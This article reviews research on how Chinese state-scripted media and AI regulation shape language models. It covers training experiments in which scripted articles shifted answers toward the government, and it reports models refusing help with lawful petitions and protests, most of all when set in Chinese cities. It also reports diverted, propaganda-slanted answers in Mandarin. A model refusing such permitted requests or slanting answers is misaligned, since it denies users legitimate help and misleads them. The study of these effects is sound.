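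OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether the companies' models had memorised text from state-coordinated media. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of such media and checked whether it could supply the rest. Five commercial models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a share as for phrases typical of the rest of CulturaX, so they had probably seen text from state-coordinated media in training.

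To find out what such text does, Waight and colleagues trained an existing model further. They chose Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, which had seen little Chinese, and gave separate copies three different diets:

1. news articles that the government had scripted;
2. other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date;
3. random Chinese documents from CulturaX, excluding both kinds of article.

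The researchers then gave each copy the same ordinary post-training in English. They asked the copies, in Chinese, 144 questions about China and compared their answers with the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, a copy gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change.

All three sets of training documents made the answers more favourable, so some of the shift comes from Chinese text in general. The scripted articles had the largest effect, even compared with other state-controlled news about the same events. The original model and the one trained on random documents both answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

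The experiment establishes cause and effect for this model because the researchers chose the training text. It doesn't measure the size of the effect in ChatGPT, because a commercial developer mixes state-written articles with a vast amount of other material and does far more post-training. A repeat with Llama 3.1 tests whether the result depends on the choice of model, but it doesn't remove those differences in training.

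The effect also spread to other languages. Among those tested, it was largest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, both of which share many characters with simplified Chinese. If mainland state media also shift a model's answers in traditional characters, those answers aren't an uncensored baseline for answers in simplified characters, and the gap between the two understates the influence of state media.

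#### Commercial models in Chinese and English

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in commercial models. They asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English, translated each pair of answers into one language and removed the labels. Nine research assistants judged which answer was more favourable to the Chinese government, and chose the one from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, their choices split about evenly.

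A language model acting as judge rated the answer in Chinese more favourable in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The share was higher for the larger model from each company. Questions from real users about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party gave similar results. These models are older, but Waight and colleagues replicated the memorisation test and the language comparison on the newest models available when the paper came out.

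This comparison can't separate the effect of state media from the effects of other differences between Chinese and English writing. Chinese authors might describe their government more warmly than foreigners do even if no official interfered, and English-language journalists might be unusually critical. The retraining experiment makes state influence more plausible, because scripted news had more effect than other Chinese text. The researchers accept that each study alone has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all of them.

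#### An effect that needs no AI regulation

In this process, officials send newspapers a script, the newspapers publish it, other sites copy it, a crawler collects the copies, and a company in California trains on them. No step involves a rule about AI, so China could repeal its Interim Measures without removing any documents from that company's training data. The effect of this process is the part of the regime effect that comes from the text alone, or Y(0, t₁) − Y(0, t₀) in the earlier notation.

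The evidence is about how favourable the answers are, and it doesn't show that state-written text also explains refusals. American models learn from the Chinese web too, yet those in Pan and Xu's study refused hardly any political questions in Chinese. That comparison isn't conclusive, because Chinese models probably learn from a larger share of state-written text. But newspaper articles that praise the party teach a model to praise it, and they contain no examples of a chatbot declining to answer.

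### The same request set in different countries

Liu and colleagues tested whether missing knowledge or general caution caused the refusals by changing only the place named in a request, such as Chengdu or Toulouse in a request for help with a petition. If either explanation were right, the change shouldn't matter much.

They wrote requests from an "ordinary citizen" about 18 policies, such as a pension reform or new rules on online speech. Each policy appears in every combination of three features:

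- **Place.** The request names two cities in China, two in a foreign democracy or two invented ones. For the pension reform these are Chengdu and Xi'an, Paris and Toulouse, and Ashford and Northgate.
- **Collective action.** The user wants help either to organise other people, for instance in a protest, strike or petition, or to research and write something alone.
- **Political direction.** The user either supports or opposes the government's policy.

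This makes 18 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 216 requests, all about lawful, peaceful activities and close to 55 words long. Another 12 requests, about events such as a charity book drive, serve as a placebo. Two AI reviewers decided whether each answer was a refusal, and their decisions closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 480. A reply that only sent the user to official channels counted as a refusal.

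The researchers sent the requests in English to ten models. Four were Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). They grouped the other two, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, separately as small open-weight models. The table gives the share of political requests that each group refused:

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign country | Set in a fictional place | Organising others | Acting alone |
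|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

#### The effect of naming China

The Chinese models refused requests set in China 62 percentage points more often than identical requests set elsewhere. Kimi, for instance, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. The gap was large for all four models, ranging from 38 points for Doubao to 79 for DeepSeek. Doubao's was the smallest because it also refused 61% of the requests set abroad. The use of fictional places rules out a reaction to any named city.

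A lack of training text is a poor explanation for a gap this large. Planning a petition requires little knowledge of local history, and Chinese models were surely trained on more text about Chengdu than about an invented town called Ashford.

However, the American models also refused requests about China more often, by 23 points, and Chinese AI rules don't explain that. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that these models refused about two thirds of the requests to organise opposition in Chinese cities and about a quarter of those to organise support. The models may have learned that organising a protest in China could get the user arrested. Whatever the reason, it might also apply to Chinese models. Subtracting the American models' gap from the Chinese models' gap leaves 39 points, which is still large.

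#### The effect of organising other people

Research on Chinese social media has found that censors often tolerate criticism of the government but remove posts that could bring people together. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether the models draw the same line. These are the refusal rates of the four Chinese models, averaged over all three kinds of place:

| | Acting alone | Organising others |
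|---|---|---|
| **Supports the government's policy** | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| **Opposes the government's policy** | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Refusals rose by 27 percentage points on average when a request involved organising, and by 15 when it involved opposition to the government. The most telling result is the 53.7% refusal rate for requests to organise peaceful support for the government. These refusals make sense if the government fears any independent organisation, but not if the model was trained only to protect it from criticism.

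This result is less certain than the effect of naming China. Organising also raised refusals of apolitical requests by 8 points, so the extra effect for political ones is about 19 points. That difference is statistically significant when the topics are treated as the sample (p = 0.037), but not when the four models are (p = 0.26). The effect also varied by model. Organising raised refusals of political requests by 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi, but lowered them by 2 for DeepSeek.

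Models from outside China also react to organising. The American models showed a rise of about 15 points and the two small open-weight models showed a rise of 43 points, although one of those two is from Meta, which is also American.

The 41.7% in the table also doesn't match how the censors reportedly behave, since these users only wanted to write something critical on their own. To check whether the Chinese models could distinguish criticism from mobilisation, the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi labelled the solitary criticism correctly 95% of the time. Doubao refused even to classify most of the requests about organising in China. The other three can evidently make the distinction, but their refusals don't follow it closely. A company has good reason to restrict more than the state would if it expects more trouble from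 answering too much than from answering too little.

#### The same experiment in Chinese

The researchers then repeated the experiment in Chinese with the Chinese models. The effect of organising hardly changed, at about 29 points, but the effect of naming China fell from 62 points to about 18. The developer, law, model and request were the same, so translation alone reduced this effect by more than two thirds.

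Part of the reason is that the models evaded more and refused less in Chinese, where about 23% of the political answers gave hedged or partial help, against 2% in English. If these answers also count as failures to help, the effect of naming China is about 32 points, still only half the English figure. Perhaps the models treat a question in Chinese as domestic even when it names Toulouse, but the published results don't include the separate refusal rates needed to check this. The coding of the Chinese answers is also preliminary.

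#### Political origin and legal cause

When refusals match a government's priorities this closely, politics is a much better explanation than poor engineering or a generally timid company. A timid company's model would also refuse the petition in Toulouse. The match does not show how the priorities got into the model, because the rules, the training text and the judgements of human raters could each produce more refusals for Chengdu than for Toulouse.

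Liu and colleagues can't separate the effects of the weights from those of the serving layer either. They suggest that the gap among open-weight models is relevant to whether restrictions are built into the weights. But that gap is only 15 points, smaller than the gap for the American models, so it is weak evidence of a Chinese restriction.

Their comparison between countries shows why they relied on changes within a model. They gave the four Chinese and four American models 58 political requests that would help an authoritarian ruler, such as a request to manipulate an election. As a placebo, they also gave the models 58 harmful requests of similar severity with no political content. The Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and 100% of the placebo requests, while the American models refused 64.7% and 94.3%. Subtracting the placebo gap of 5.7 points from the political gap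 of 24.1 gives a difference-in-differences of 18.4 points.

That effect disappears if the researchers leave out GPT-4o and Gemini, which changes the estimate to −0.9. The placebo is also at its ceiling. A model that already refuses every harmful request can't show more caution, so the subtraction may remove too little.

### Questions about 37 countries and territories

Liu and colleagues asked for help with political activity, whereas CEIAS asked for information. CEIAS found that Chinese models sometimes bring up China when asked about another country. It put 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories to DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5, in English on 2 and 3 April 2026 and in Mandarin on 28 and 29 April. The questions ranged from cuisine and geography to human rights, protests and the war in Ukraine.

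The main measure is the share of answers that scored 2 or 3 on the scale of slant, which means that material about China displaced much or nearly all of the answer. On the ten topics where CEIAS compares the languages, that share rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

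GLM-5 would look almost unaffected if tested only in English, while Qwen's rate was about the same in both languages. The ranking of the four models therefore depends on the language of the test.

Questions about food, geography and education rarely led to problematic answers. Questions about a country's policy towards Taiwan led to them most often, in 71% of the English answers and 95% of the Mandarin ones. For questions about how a country treats its political opposition, the share was 23% in English and 65% in Mandarin.

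CEIAS reports that the topic triggered this behaviour and that a country's relations with China made no difference. Liu and colleagues found that the place matters a great deal, but they compared China with the rest of the world, while CEIAS compared foreign countries with one another. CEIAS left China out of its 37 countries because official Chinese positions would hardly be a digression in an answer about China.

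Taiwan was the exception. CEIAS counted 81% of the 160 answers about it as seriously slanted, including answers to harmless questions. Qwen, which was the least affected by translation, had the highest rate on Taiwan, at 97.5%. When asked about Taiwan's cuisine, it began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

#### How far to trust the increase in Mandarin

CEIAS asked each question only once in each language. It set the temperature to zero, which reduces random variation but doesn't guarantee the same answer from every host. No blinded human reviewers checked Claude's scores. If Claude grades official slogans more harshly in Chinese than in English, some of the increase comes from the grader. Translating a sample of answers into one language before grading, as Waight and colleagues did for their research assistants, would show how much.

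The requests went through OpenRouter, so the hosts that ran the models are also uncertain. The two runs were nearly four weeks apart, and a change of host during April would look like an effect of language. The increase from 8% to 62% is too large to dismiss for this reason, but alternating the languages on the same days would have removed the doubt.

CEIAS thinks the behaviour probably stems from China's AI regulation. The rules give companies a reason to prepare safe answers on sensitive topics. An answer that leaves out Australia and repeats Xi Jinping's slogans looks like a prepared answer that the model used in the wrong place. According to CEIAS, 68% of the seriously slanted answers were complete diversions of this kind.

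The increase in slant when models answer in Mandarin is much weaker evidence of regulation's effect. State media repeat the same slogans, and a model that answers in Chinese draws more on their text. CEIAS tested no American models, so it can't show how much slant any model would produce in Mandarin. Waight and colleagues found that American models' answers about Russia and North Korea were also often more favourable in Chinese than in English, and no AI rule required that. Sending the same 40 questions to GPT and Claude in both languages would provide a baseline.

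### Language effects outside China

Waight and colleagues also looked for the pattern where Chinese censorship plays no part. They chose 37 countries, such as Denmark, Vietnam and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of one language's speakers. They asked two OpenAI and two Anthropic models about each country's government in the local language and in English, with about 134 questions per country.

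In countries where the press is less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, they were about as favourable or somewhat less so. The developers and their home country were the same throughout, so national AI rules are unlikely to explain the pattern.

The pattern could also come from foreign coverage rather than state control of the media. Foreign journalists write more critically about Turkmenistan than about Denmark, and that alone would make the Turkmen answers look favourable beside the English ones. The pattern held when the researchers used Chinese or Spanish for comparison instead of English, which makes a peculiarity of English less likely, but Spanish newspapers may be just as critical of Turkmenistan as English-language ones.

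Safety measures can vary by language too. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study in which Urman and Makhortykh asked chatbots about the Russian government in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Google's chatbot followed known Russian information controls more closely when the question was in Russian. Google is an American company, and someone could ask the same questions in Russian from Riga or New York, where Russian law doesn't apply.

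A difference between a model's answers in two languages can also be harmless or even helpful. Waight and colleagues ran a small study of childhood vaccination schedules, which health authorities set differently from country to country. Their results suggest that these authorities also influence models' answers, particularly where one country has most of a language's speakers. A parent who asks in Danish probably lives in Denmark and needs the Danish schedule, so a different answer in English may not be an error. To find out whether a chatbot is responding to the language or to the user's country, a tester would have to ask in each language from both Copenhagen and London.
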